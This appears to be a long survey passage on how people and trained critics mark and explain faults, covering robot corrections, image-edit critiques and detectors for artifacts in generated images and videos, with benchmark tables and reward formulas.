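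Suppose delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are equally likely and the program takes a step every 0.1 seconds. The four steps that ran from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before the key press then get a quarter of the credit each, and all other steps get none. The program will sometimes get credit for the wrong step, but these errors tend to average out over many key presses.

A key press doesn't show what was wrong, so TAMER can use only its timing. A sentence can narrow the time down further. "You let go too early" refers to the moment when the gripper opened, however long the speaker took to say it. The robot systems from 2023 and 2024 didn't use this information and relied on a fixed window instead. *Yell At Your Robot* also saves the two seconds before each remark and includes them in retraining, which should help the high-level policy issue the correction slightly earlier than the person did.

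Liu and colleagues' system, OLAF, changes the record of what the robot did just before the user stopped it. The user watches the robot, presses a stop button and types a correction such as "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left." OLAF then gives the language model GPT-4 the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and a list of simple movements, each along or around a single axis. GPT-4 chooses the movement that best fits the correction. OLAF adds this movement to each of the last 15 steps before the stop, or about two seconds, and retrains the robot to imitate the altered recording.

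Without this change, a robot that learns from its own recordings can also learn its mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that accidentally dropped an object. Ordinary imitation taught the robot to repeat the movement that had released the object, so it dropped the object again.

The OLAF experiments compared corrections containing different amounts of information on four simulated tasks. The averages below come from the results for each task.

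| How the researchers altered the last two seconds | Average success |
|---|---|
| Not at all, the robot imitated its original recording | 46.0% |
| GPT-4 chose a movement without any correction | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 used a short correction that named the object, such as "Move closer to the cup" | 57.4% |
| GPT-4 used a detailed correction that also gave a direction | 63.8% |

Detailed corrections raised success by 17.8 points, but more than half of this gain came without words, from GPT-4's knowledge of the task and from the stop button, which marked the two seconds to change. Naming only the object added 2 points, which is within the variation between training runs, and also giving the direction added another 6.4. The words therefore helped most when they stated the dimension of movement, which is the kind of location that suits a robot.

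The exact timing within the window seems to have mattered less. On one task, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose a separate movement for each of the 15 steps. The success rate was 60.7%, compared with 59.0% when GPT-4 chose one movement for all 15.

A fixed window works less well when people speak before an error. In the RT-H experiments, people corrected the robot both when it had gone wrong and when they expected it to. Someone watching the trail-mix robot might tell it to change the angle of the scoop before it spills any nuts. The two seconds before that remark may contain nothing wrong, so a system that always relabels them could alter good movements. The time of a remark helps locate the error, but the system still has to work out whether the speaker means something that has already happened or something they expect.

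### Corrections to a whole path or a preference

Some corrections apply to a whole action rather than to one moment. "Stay away from the sofa" applies to every point on a drone's path, and marking each point would be tedious. *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) turns such a sentence into a short program that edits a planned path.

The robot's path is a list of points, each with three coordinates and a speed. OVITA gives a language model the user's sentence and a description of the surroundings, and the model writes a plan and Python code to carry it out. For "Move closer to the cassette while maintaining a constant speed throughout", the code in one example moves each point a tenth of the way towards the cassette and sets every speed to the same value. An optional final step keeps the new path smooth and within the robot's limits, changing the code's output as little as possible.

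Code can pick out parts of a path that would be awkward to mark. It can raise every point slightly but lower the destination, insert a spiral halfway along, or move the path left by exactly 0.2 units. The user sees the old and new paths with a plain-language explanation of the code, and can then ask for further changes.

Maurya and colleagues tested OVITA on 230 paths with three language models. Participants could refine each result with feedback, and a different participant then judged whether it matched the instruction. On average, 81.4% of results scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Each edit took about 12 seconds, which is acceptable for a plan but far too slow to stop a robot that is about to knock over a cup. The models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably score higher and run faster.

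OVITA also shows the limits of words alone. "Closer" doesn't specify a distance, and the tenth in the cassette example came from the model. Maurya and colleagues warn that the system may misread words such as "very" and "relatively slower". They also found that a second remark could refer to either the original path or the edited one, so they added a control that lets the user choose between them. That choice is a kind of marking, although it takes only one click.

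A person may also object to what the robot pays attention to. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, in which a correction changes the robot's list of relevant features. A feature is something the robot can measure, such as its distance from a laptop. The robot scores a possible path by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

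score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The robot then follows the path with the highest score. If the laptop isn't on the list, the robot may carry a full cup of coffee over it.

When a user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX first uses a language model to check whether any existing feature covers the complaint. If none does, the model names a new one, here the distance from the laptop, and writes code to measure it. The model then infers the purpose behind the remark and broadens the feature where appropriate, so that the robot also avoids phones and other electronics. Finally, it removes irrelevant features, such as the distance from a wooden bowl. The robot learns the features' weights separately, from demonstrations.

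This correction is therefore tied to a feature. The time of the remark hardly matters, and the correction still applies if a phone replaces the laptop on the table tomorrow. A box around the laptop in one camera image would show which object the user meant, but not that the user cared about electronics.

In seven simulated scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model for a complete new list in a single request did better in some scenarios but was erratic, scoring 0.99 in one and 0.64 in another. FLEX's separate steps evidently helped GPT-4o, the model used, but a stronger model might need less guidance.

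In another test with a simulated robot arm, FLEX needed only one or two corrections to learn the preference and kept its high score as more corrections followed. The other methods got worse because they accumulated irrelevant features or fitted the latest situation too closely. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX higher than both single-purpose methods at understanding what they meant. For safety, they watched the robot in simulation, so the study doesn't show how well people can correct a physical robot by typing.

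Words can convey reasons and degrees, but a system benefits only if its designers have given it a way to use them. If the user tells FLEX "Stay even further away from the laptop", it identifies the laptop as relevant but ignores "even further", because it doesn't use corrections to set the weights. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for coffee and electronics but may fail when someone has an unusual preference.

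### Written critiques of images

A finished image doesn't change over time, so the timing of a remark doesn't help to locate a fault. The receiver has only the words and the picture. ReflectionFlow, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses both without identifying the faulty region. A VLM writes a critique of a generated image, and an image generator then makes another attempt using the prompt, the flawed image and the critique. The cycle can repeat several times. To teach the generator to respond to critiques, the researchers trained it on examples that each contained a flawed image, a critique and a better image.

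Critiques in words alone suit the faults that are hardest to mark on an image. "The snake is missing" and "this should be a watercolour" are clear without a box showing where the fault is. The generator is also free to rearrange the whole picture to make room for the snake, but it can then change things that nobody complained about. ReflectionFlow also generates multiple candidates and rewrites prompts, so an improvement in its final images isn't due to the critiques alone.

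*RePlan* (Qu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) takes only words from the user, but a VLM turns them into regions before editing starts. It is designed for instructions about what to edit, so it would need an extra step to handle a critique that only describes a fault.

In one example, the image shows a cluttered desk and the instruction is to replace "the cup that has been used and left" with a potted plant. The VLM finds two candidates and selects the red cup because it appears empty, while the glass still has water in it. It then outputs a box for the cup with the hint "Replace this red cup with a small potted plant", a box for the glass with the hint "Keep this glass unchanged", and a general hint to leave the rest of the image alone.

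The image editor is a diffusion model that divides the picture into small patches. Normally every patch can use every word of the instruction, so an edit meant for one cup can spread to another. In RePlan, patches inside a box can use only that box's hint and the general hint, and patches outside the boxes can use only the general hint. All patches can still use information from each other, which lets an edit blend into its surroundings and extend past the box if necessary. The editor needs no extra training for this, and it can make several changes at once. Five edits took 54 seconds together and 221 seconds one after another.

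Qu and colleagues trained the VLM that plans the edits with GRPO, using about 1,000 instructions and no examples of finished edits. A larger VLM rewarded a plan if the resulting edit changed the right target, had the intended effect and left the rest alone. The reward for leaving the rest alone counted only to the extent that the edit worked, so the planner couldn't earn it by changing nothing.

To test the system, they built IV-Edit, a benchmark of about 800 instructions for crowded photographs, slides, tables and other images without a single dominant subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each edit from 1 to 5 on four measures, and the overall score is their average. A separate weighted score gives less credit for an unchanged background if the requested edit failed. All the results below use FLUX.1 Kontext as the editor.

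| What the editor received | Rest of image unchanged | Overall | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 2.88 | 3.22 | 2.49 |
| An instruction reworded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.61 | 3.23 | 2.71 |
| Boxes and hints from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | 2.95 | 1.93 |
| Boxes and hints from RePlan's trained planner | 3.64 | 3.46 | 2.55 |

RePlan mainly helped the editor leave the rest of the image unchanged. The score for achieving the requested effect fell slightly, from 2.73 to 2.59. When twelve people compared edits of 100 images, they preferred RePlan for 35 and the original editor for 15, and judged the other 50 ties.

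The middle rows of the table complicate the argument for turning words into regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped more by clarifying the instruction than by drawing boxes, and on the weighted score its reworded instructions beat RePlan. Its boxes made the results worse than no boxes, and Qu and colleagues found that it reasoned well but often put them in the wrong place. A system that infers locations badly can therefore make the results worse, and in 2025 a general-purpose VLM needed specific training to infer them well.

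With that training, inferred regions worked nearly as well as regions that people had supplied. On two older benchmarks with simpler images, Qu and colleagues gave the editor either RePlan's boxes or regions based on the datasets' own annotations. On MagicBrush, the average pixel error fell from 0.0654 without regions to 0.0539 with RePlan's boxes and 0.0516 with the annotated regions. On SmartEdit, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.817 without regions to 0.900 with RePlan's boxes and 0.933 with the annotated regions. RePlan's boxes thus produced about 83% of the annotated regions' improvement on the first measure and 72% on the second, and they did slightly better than the annotated regions on some other measures. This is the best evidence here that a critic can often let the system mark the region, at least when the picture is simple and the words are clear.

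The boxes also don't have to be exact. Qu and colleagues moved the corners of RePlan's boxes in random directions by a set percentage of each box's width or height, then measured the overall IV-Edit score again.

| Size of the disturbance | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.46 |
| 10% | 3.46 |
| 20% | 3.45 |
| 50% | 3.45 |
| 70% | 3.35 |

A 50% disturbance is large, since a box shifted sideways by half its width already fails the usual IoU threshold. Much of the disagreement between annotators about box edges may therefore make little difference to a repair. The editor can edit beyond the box, and the hint still describes the object, so "this red cup" can make up for a box that covers only part of the cup.

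Random shifts usually leave a box near its original target, so the test doesn't cover boxes on the wrong object. A planner that misinterprets the instruction may draw a perfect box around the glass of water. IV-Edit doesn't fully test this risk either, because Qu and colleagues removed instructions with ambiguous targets when they built it. They let users change the boxes or hints before the editor runs, so someone can start with words alone and mark the place only if the planner's box is on the wrong object.

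## The case for a trained critic that marks and explains faults

People can't mark every output that needs a critique. SDG-30K's annotators took about two minutes per image, and at that rate 100,000 images would take about 3,600 hours. In reinforcement learning, the generator also changes as it trains, so each round produces new images that the old marks don't fit. A trained critic can mark these images as they appear.

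A critic that marks a fault and explains it also gives people something to check. A score of 3 out of 5 is hard to dispute, but anyone can count the fingers in a box labelled "left hand has six fingers". The same critique lets an image editor repaint the box, a developer filter out images with serious faults, and a training method penalise only the marked region.

The case for a trained critic depends on the critic finding real faults and accurately describing what is inside the boxes it draws. Three critics, RAHF, ImageDoctor and the SDG detector, link words to places, each more directly than the last.

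### RAHF: separate heatmaps, scores and words

Liang, He, Li and colleagues introduced RAHF (Rich Automatic Human Feedback) in 2023 and trained it on the clicks, scores and marked words in RichHF-18K. RAHF divides the image into patches, represents each patch and each word of the prompt as a list of numbers, and combines information across all of them. The numbers for a patch showing a black cat can then reflect that the prompt asked for a yellow one.

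Three components use these numbers. One puts the patches back in their places and enlarges the result into a heatmap. Another turns the same grid into a score, such as one for plausibility. The last copies the prompt and tags each word, such as "yellow", that the image does not match.

RAHF has to produce two heatmaps and four scores, so the researchers put the name of the output they wanted, such as "implausibility heatmap", in front of the prompt. RAHF's artifact heatmaps then had an average correlation of 0.556 with the human ones, where 1 means the two maps rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. When each output had its own component and the prompt stayed the same, the correlation fell to 0.425, below the 0.506 of ResNet-50, an older image-recognition network that the researchers trained for comparison.

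RAHF located mismatches much less well, with a correlation of 0.212. It also missed most of the mismatched words, tagging only 34% of those that people had marked. Of the words it did tag, 61% were ones that people had marked.

RAHF doesn't link the words it tags to the areas highlighted on its heatmap, or explain the artifacts it marks. Even so, Liang and colleagues turned its heatmaps into masks for repainting faulty regions, and used its plausibility scores to select training images for another generator, Muse. People preferred the retrained Muse in about 52% of comparisons and the original in 17%. But that experiment used only whole-image scores, so it doesn't show that locating the faults helped.

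### ImageDoctor: reasoning before the heatmap

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that works in three steps, "look-think-predict". A VLM first writes the coordinates of regions that may contain faults. It then writes its reasoning about the image and gives four scores. Finally, a small added network combines the VLM's output with the image to draw one heatmap for artifacts and one for mismatches.

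RichHF-18K contains no written reasons, so Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write them. They gave it the image, copies with the faulty regions circled, and the human scores, and told it to explain each score as if it were the original evaluator, without mentioning the heatmaps. Gemini wrote one sentence for each kind of score, so a single sentence on plausibility might have to cover two bad hands and a melted cup. The boxes came from the high-intensity areas of the human heatmaps.

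After training on these examples, ImageDoctor was trained further with GRPO, using the sum of three rewards. One was for boxes that covered the hot areas, included little else and didn't overlap. The other two were for scores and heatmaps close to the human ones. None of the rewards depended on whether the reasoning was true.

ImageDoctor's heatmaps were only slightly better than RAHF's, with correlations of 0.571 for artifacts and 0.225 for mismatches. The average correlation between its scores and human scores was much higher, at 0.741 compared with 0.586, though ImageDoctor also used a newer underlying model. The "look" step mattered most for mismatches. In the version before GRPO, leaving the boxes out of the training examples lowered the mismatch correlation from 0.224 to 0.160, while leaving out the reasoning lowered it to 0.190.

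### The SDG detector: a list of separate faults

The SDG detector, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, is a VLM that gives its whole answer as text. It first summarises the prompt, then describes the faults, and then their locations. After this reasoning, it lists each fault with its own box, type, description and importance from 1 to 100. For the ballerina on the skateboard, it gave each malformed hand an importance of 22, the slightly distorted face 32, and her failure to be upside down 95.

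Training began with imitation of the examples in SDG-30K. A language model learns to write one exact string of digits, so a coordinate of 601 can count as just as wrong as 900 when the annotator's box says 600. To make the detector less sensitive to exact values, the researchers made three copies of each example and shifted every coordinate by a random amount of up to 10 units, on a scale where the image is 1,000 units wide. This is a large shift for a small fault, since moving all four edges of a 41 by 52 unit box inwards by 10 would leave an IoU of only 0.32 with the original box. The shifts barely changed artifact localization (BoxF1@0.5 was 0.255 with them and 0.253 without), but they raised the mismatch score from 0.360 to 0.376.

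The second stage was GRPO. The detector wrote eight answers for each image, and software scored each one:

reward = 0.6 × place + 0.25 × description + 0.15 × importance

An answer in the wrong format scored −1. For other answers, the software paired predicted boxes with reference boxes. Each pair scored its IoU minus a penalty for the distance between the centres, and the software subtracted 0.5 for each unpaired box. The description score was another model's estimate of how similar the two descriptions were in meaning, and the importance score was lower the more the two importance ratings differed. The software divided each total by the number of predicted or reference boxes, whichever was larger.

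Suppose an image has two malformed hands and the detector marks only one. Its output for that hand scores 0.7 for place, 0.9 for description and 0.8 for importance. Missing the other hand reduces the place score to (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.1 and halves the other two scores to 0.45 and 0.4, so the reward is about 0.23. If the detector had marked and described both hands as well as it did the first, the reward would have been about 0.77.

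GRPO took 36 hours on 16 processors, compared with 2 hours for the first stage, and it improved localization only a little.

### How accurately critics find the place

Zhang and colleagues compared the detector with two general-purpose VLMs, which received the same instructions but no special training. The last row gives the agreement between the sixteen new annotators and the original ones.

| Critic | Artifacts, BoxF1@0.5 | Mismatches, BoxF1@0.5 | Right on images without artifacts | Right on images without mismatches |
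|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.035 | 0.292 | 11.8% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.200 | 0.307 | 7.6% | 67.2% |
| SDG before GRPO | 0.255 | 0.376 | 69.7% | 79.9% |
| SDG after GRPO | 0.263 | 0.387 | 56.0% | 73.2% |
| New annotators | 0.278 | 0.409 | 77.4% | 81.8% |

The detector places boxes nearly as well as the new annotators, but those annotators agreed poorly with the original ones, so its boxes still often differ from the reference. GPT-5.4's very low artifact score comes partly from loose boxes. It scored 0.237 at an IoU threshold of 0.1, and only about 15% of its roughly correct boxes also passed the stricter test, compared with 65% for SDG. GPT-5.4 did much better on mismatches, which have larger boxes.

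Newer general-purpose models have narrowed the gap on some kinds of image. Du, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *VIEScore2*, divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid and compared the cells each critic marked with the cells people marked. The table gives the average IoU for images with faults. HAD is a dataset of malformed human bodies, and VIEScore2 is the researchers' own trained critic.

| Critic | RichHF-18K | SDG-30K | HAD |
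|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF | 0.285 | 0.068 | 0.164 |
| ImageDoctor | 0.284 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| SDG detector | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.154 |
| VIEScore2 | 0.299 | 0.102 | 0.197 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.156 | 0.078 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.167 | 0.084 | 0.142 |

These figures can't be compared with BoxF1, because one cell is large enough to hold the ballerina's whole hand. They show how much a trained critic depends on its training data. RAHF and ImageDoctor were trained on RichHF-18K and did badly on SDG-30K. The SDG detector, trained on SDG-30K, scored below both general-purpose models on RichHF-18K. On HAD, GPT-5.6-sol beat every specialised critic in the comparison.

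The SDG-30K scores need some caution because Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose open model with no special training, scored 0.114 there, above both GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It scored no more than 0.044 on the other five datasets. Its SDG-30K score may be higher because the mismatch boxes in that dataset are large, which would favour a critic that marks large areas.

### False alarms

GPT-5.4 marked at least one artifact in 88% of the SDG-30K images that had none, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 92%. Their F1 scores for deciding whether an image had an artifact were 0.736 and 0.733, about the same as the roughly 0.74 that a critic would get by always answering "yes".

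The SDG detector raised far fewer false alarms, but GRPO increased them. The detector marked an artifact in 30% of the artifact-free images before GRPO and in 44% afterwards. The reward may have encouraged this, because it deducted 0.8 from the place score when the detector missed every fault in an image, but only 0.3 when it marked faults in a clean image. In addition, about three quarters of the training images contained a fault, so marking something was usually right.

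If the test images have the same mix of faults as the whole dataset, the original annotators found no artifact in about 27% of the images where the final detector marks one. For images where the new annotators marked one, the figure is about 17%. Some of the detector's apparent false alarms may be real faults that the original annotators missed, but its higher rate suggests that many are not.

Zhang and colleagues also observed that ImageDoctor tends to highlight faces and hands that are anatomically correct. They show examples but don't count how often this happens. The training data could explain it, because many images in the collection that RichHF-18K was drawn from show distorted bodies, such as hands with more than five fingers. The RichHF-18K test set is also poor at revealing false alarms. Only 69 of its 995 images have no marked artifact, so a critic that reported an artifact in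 every image would get an F1 of about 0.96. ImageDoctor's best F1 on this test was 0.952 in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

A critic can learn that hands are often faulty without learning what a faulty hand looks like. To prevent this, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose-to-Generate*, trained a critic called ARGUS on extra images of clearly visible, correct hands and limbs. This seems sensible, although they don't report separately how much it reduced false alarms.

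How often a model raises false alarms also depends on its instructions. In *SalArt-VQA*, GPT-5.4 had almost the opposite problem, raising no false alarms on 356 real photographs but detecting only 4.6% of the faults in generated images. There it had to say whether the image contained a salient artifact, whereas under the SDG instructions it was given seven kinds of artifact and had to report every issue. The fault-free images differed too, since those in SDG-30K were generated. On the same SalArt-VQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 99.4% of the faults but also reported faults in half of the real photographs. A developer who wants to use such a model as a critic therefore has to measure false alarms with the instructions and kind of images it will be given.

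### Whether the words and the mark come from the same judgment

A person who sees a hand with six fingers can point to it and say what is wrong, and both acts come from the same observation. A model that outputs a box and a description might instead have learned separately that boxes often go on hands and that descriptions often mention fingers, and its output would look just as convincing.

ARGUS provides evidence that a critic can learn to name faults fairly well while pointing at the wrong place. Li and colleagues rewarded their critic for naming the right kind of fault only if its boxes overlapped the reference boxes with an average IoU of at least 0.5. When they removed this condition, its F1 for detecting faults fell only from 0.832 to 0.789, but its average box overlap fell from 0.754 to 0.425. The drop in overlap is the firmer finding, because it isn't clear exactly what the F1 counts.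 Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision and recall on the same test would imply about 770 false alarms, but the test contains only 198 fault-free images.

*SalArt-VQA* also tests whether a model's answers about the same fault are consistent. Four separate questions cover whether there is an artifact, which part of the image it affects, which box contains it and what is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 20 VLMs, answered all four correctly for only 53% of the faulty images. In the other cases where it detected a fault, it chose the wrong place, the wrong description, or both.

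Another approach is to remove the written reasoning and see whether the marks change. Guo and colleagues replaced ImageDoctor's reasoning with a fixed placeholder, and its heatmaps were nearly as good. On one measure of overlap, artifact heatmaps fell from 0.412 to 0.405, while mismatch heatmaps rose from 0.108 to 0.121. Reasoning may have helped during training, but the finished model's heatmaps hardly depend on it. A reader therefore can't assume that a sentence about a melted cup explains why the model marked the cup red.

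The same kind of test on SDG gave mixed results. A version that went through GRPO without reasoning was worse at locating mismatches (BoxF1@0.5 fell from 0.387 to 0.352), but it was better at locating artifacts (0.263 to 0.288) and raised fewer false alarms about them. Reasoning may help with mismatches because finding one requires a comparison with the prompt, and writing out what the prompt asks for makes that easier, whereas an artifact is visible without the prompt. Gemini also wrote the reasoning in the training data after being given the annotators' boxes, so that reasoning may not describe a useful way to search for artifacts.

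Learning to write descriptions made little difference to the boxes either. When Zhang and colleagues left the descriptions out of the first stage of training, the box score fell from 0.255 to 0.250 for artifacts and from 0.376 to 0.358 for mismatches. Training a model to locate faults or to explain them therefore improves the other skill only slightly, if at all.

SDG's descriptions seem to match the human ones closely, with an average similarity of 0.904 for artifacts. However, this score covers only boxes that overlap a reference box of the same type with an IoU of at least 0.1. If the detector wrongly marks a fault on a normal hand, the description of that fault isn't scored. This is why GPT-5.4 could score 0.868 on descriptions despite placing few artifact boxes well. The measure also compares general meaning, so "six fingers on the left hand" and "fused fingers on the left hand" may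 score as similar although at most one is right.

VIEScore2's model outputs only scores and the grid cells that contain each type of fault, and a fixed program turns these into sentences. The sentences therefore always match the cells, but they can only tell the user that a certain part of the image has an artifact, not that, for example, a hand has six fingers.

A more direct test is to change the marked region and leave everything else the same. If a critic marks a hand as faulty because it has six fingers, removing the extra finger should make the criticism disappear, while changing a lamp elsewhere in the image should not. Researchers have run similar tests on VLMs that answer questions about photographs. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions that a model attended to most reduced its accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions reduced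 it only to 77.7%.

Written explanations have done less well. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, used an image editor to change the things a model's explanation had cited, then checked whether the answer and explanation changed to match. They found substantial gaps in faithfulness across several models. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test, with about 5,300 pairs of images that differed by one object. It compared how far removing the object shifted each model's answer with whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. The correlation was weak for all eight models. It averaged 0.30 and 0.26 on the two datasets when the models answered first and then explained, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned first.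 ImageDoctor and SDG both reason first, but the models tested were general question-answering models, and training on faults could change the result.

*SalArt-VQA* comes closest to such a test for faults. It includes 119 pairs, each with a generated image and a copy in which the researchers redrew one body region to introduce a fault. They asked about that fault in the original image too, where the correct answer to the questions about its place, box and description was "none of these". Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't get all three right for any of the originals, whereas people did for 99%. The originals may contain other small flaws, but the available answers didn't describe them, so the model evidently chose places and descriptions for faults that weren't there.

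The papers on ImageDoctor and SDG don't report a test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues did rerun their detector after an image editor had repaired the faults it had reported, and it found fewer faults. But they counted faults over the whole image and didn't check whether the detector stopped reporting each fault where the editor had repaired it. They acknowledge that the detector could still be marking hands and faces whether or not they are faulty.

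## Faults in sound and video, which have a start and an end

A critique of a video or an audio recording has to convey when something goes wrong as well as what and where. In one generated video, a wooden plank on the ground lifts and turns upright by itself between 7.25 and 7.75 seconds. A viewer given only a box around the plank wouldn't know which half second to watch.

Faults can also move during a clip, and some are mismatches between two moments. Suppose a man in a red jacket walks behind a pillar and comes out in a blue jacket. Every frame looks normal on its own, so a viewer can find the fault only by comparing frames from before and after. One annotator might mark the moment he reappears, another the whole time he is out of sight, and a third everything after the change.

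IoU works for time as it does for boxes. If a critic reports that the plank moved between 7.5 and 8 seconds, and the correct interval is the same length but offset by a quarter of a second, the two intervals share 0.25 seconds and together cover 0.75, so the IoU is one third. For a fault this short, an error of a quarter of a second is enough to bring the IoU below a threshold of 0.5.

### What people mark in generated videos

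*GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) contains annotations of 16,356 videos that three generators (Sora, Pika and VideoCrafter2) made from 5,452 prompts. Each annotator watched a video to the end before marking anything. For each fault, they chose a category, such as shape, motion or physics, and described the fault in their own words. They could also draw a box around it where it began and another where it ended, and software filled in the boxes between. If the software moves the box in a straight line, a hand that swings up and back down gets a box that stays at the bottom unless the annotator adds another at the top of the swing.

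In pilot tests, people were inconsistent about what counted as an artifact, so Kang and colleagues allowed at most five faults per video and asked for the most noticeable ones. Only one person annotated each video, so we can't tell from the dataset whether two people would mark the same fault at the same time. The share of a video's frames and pixels inside boxes correlated only weakly with the annotator's quality rating (−0.26). A face that dissolves for half a second may bother people more than a wall that shimmers throughout.

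*Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeeptraceReward, a dataset of 4,334 faults that make generated videos look fake. Annotators went through 3,318 videos frame by frame and marked each fault with a box, a start time and an end time. They also wrote explanations for 63% of the faults. The average fault lasted 4.0 seconds and the average video 5.7, so a critic that always answered "the whole video" would often be roughly right about when the fault occurred.

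The researchers then trained a VLM with 7 billion parameters to judge whether a video was generated, explain the fault, draw a box around it and give its start and end times. Its overall score, the average of four results, was 70.2, compared with 35.5 for GPT-5.

| Result (out of 100) | GPT-5 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real from generated videos | 90.7 | 99.4 |
| Explanation | 40.9 | 70.6 |
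| Overlap of boxes (IoU) | 10.4 | 32.6 |
| Timing (100 minus the error) | 0.0 | 78.1 |

Timing accounts for more than half of the trained model's lead. GPT-5's zero may mean that it gave no usable times, rather than wrong ones, because versions of the trained model that had never learned to give times also scored exactly zero.

Fu and colleagues conclude that explaining a fault is easiest for models, drawing a box around it is harder, and giving its start and end times is hardest. Their results are mixed on whether boxes or times are harder. The model in the table had a larger error for times (21.9) than for box positions (13.6), but a version that started from another VLM, Qwen 2.5 VL, had a larger error for box positions (63.0) than for times (56.2). Learning to give times also did little to improve explanations or boxes. Without it, the explanation score was 71.6 and the box overlap was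 32.4. Describing faults and locating them are similarly separate skills in image critics.

### Comparing neighbouring frames

Kang and colleagues used 1,000 of their videos to build and test a fault detector. It takes five frames, a tenth of a second apart, and looks for faults in the middle one. A network turns each frame into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers describing what is at each position. For each position, the detector combines the features from all five frames, giving more weight to the more relevant frames. If a fingertip is missing from the middle frame but present in the other four, the combined features can reflect the difference. Another network then uses the combined features to draw boxes around suspected faults.

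A separate captioning network describes the region inside each box. It was trained on boxes that people drew, but in use it receives the detector's boxes. If the detector boxes a normal hand, the captioning network will still describe a fault there.

Evaluators usually measure such detectors by average precision. They rank the boxes by the detector's confidence, then average the precision as they count more boxes down the ranking.

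| Frames the detector received | IoU of at least 0.25 | IoU of at least 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 13.2% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| One | 10.3% | 5.7% | 0% |

The detector does better than random boxes, which would score about 1% at the loosest threshold, and the neighbouring frames help. It still misses or misplaces most faults. Kang and colleagues show examples of its captions but don't measure how often the captions are right.

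Five frames also cover only 0.4 seconds. That is enough to detect a flicker or a sudden jump, but if the man spends two seconds behind the pillar, the detector never receives the red jacket and the blue one in the same five frames.

### Deciding what to check

*Verus-Insight* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM that receives frames from the whole video. The model lists things to check, checks each one, gives times and boxes for the faults it finds, and then decides whether the video is real or generated. A check can compare different moments, such as whether the scratches on a metal sign stay in the same positions, which is useful for faults that no single frame shows.

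The training data came from faults that people had marked. For each one, the researchers added a neutral question that didn't reveal the answer. They also added roughly twice as many questions about things that were normal, so that the model wouldn't learn to answer "yes" every time.

They also wanted to know which simpler skill the model should practise first, and compared three tasks:

- In observation, the model receives a time interval and boxes and describes the fault there.
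- In localization, it receives a description of a fault and gives the interval and boxes.
- In tracking, it receives a box around an object at one moment and gives the object's position at other moments, without judging whether anything is wrong.

After each kind of practice, they trained the model on the full process, with or without times and boxes in its answers. The table gives the F1 score for finding the faults that people marked in a development set.

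| Practice task | Answers without times and boxes | Answers with times and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Localization | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Tracking | 16.1 | 18.3 |

The final system uses tracking and drops the other two tasks, but the evidence for this choice is slight. The development set contains 545 faults, so if the model marks about as many faults as people did, two points of F1 amount to roughly a dozen faults. Tracking also helped only when the model had to include times and boxes in its answers.

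The last stage of training was GRPO. An answer earned nothing if its verdict on the video was wrong. With a correct verdict on a generated video, the reward was

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × F1 for the faults found

If annotators marked five faults and the model reports three, two of them correctly, the F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 5) = 0.5 and the reward is 0.6. For a real video, the reward for a correct verdict was 1 if the model reported no faults and 0.2 if it reported any.

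Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether a reported fault matched one that people had marked. It compared only the descriptions, not the times or boxes, so a critique that reports merged fingers at the wrong second earns full credit, both in this reward and in the final tests. Zhang, Shi and colleagues criticise DeeptraceReward's scoring for not requiring a claim to be right in meaning, place and time together, but their own scoring doesn't require that either.

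In *VIDEOVERITAS*, Tan, Lan and colleagues (2026) first rewarded their model for locating ordinary objects and events, with half of the reward for overlap in time and half for overlap between boxes. When they then trained it to detect generated videos, they rewarded only the verdict and the format of the answer, not the location of any faults.

The next table compares these systems on DeeptraceReward and on Verus-Bench, a new test with 96 real and 96 generated videos. "Verdict" is the average of two accuracies, one on real videos and one on generated videos.

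| System | Verus-Bench, faults found (F1) | Verus-Bench, verdict | DeeptraceReward, faults found (F1) | DeeptraceReward, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the base of Verus-Insight | 7.6 | 66.7% | 3.4 | 48.8% |
| VideoVeritas | 5.3 | 79.2% | 8.5 | 91.1% |
| Verus-Insight | 16.0 | 89.1% | 35.4 | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5 | 89.1% | 18.1 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.6 | 88.0% | 25.5 | 90.5% |

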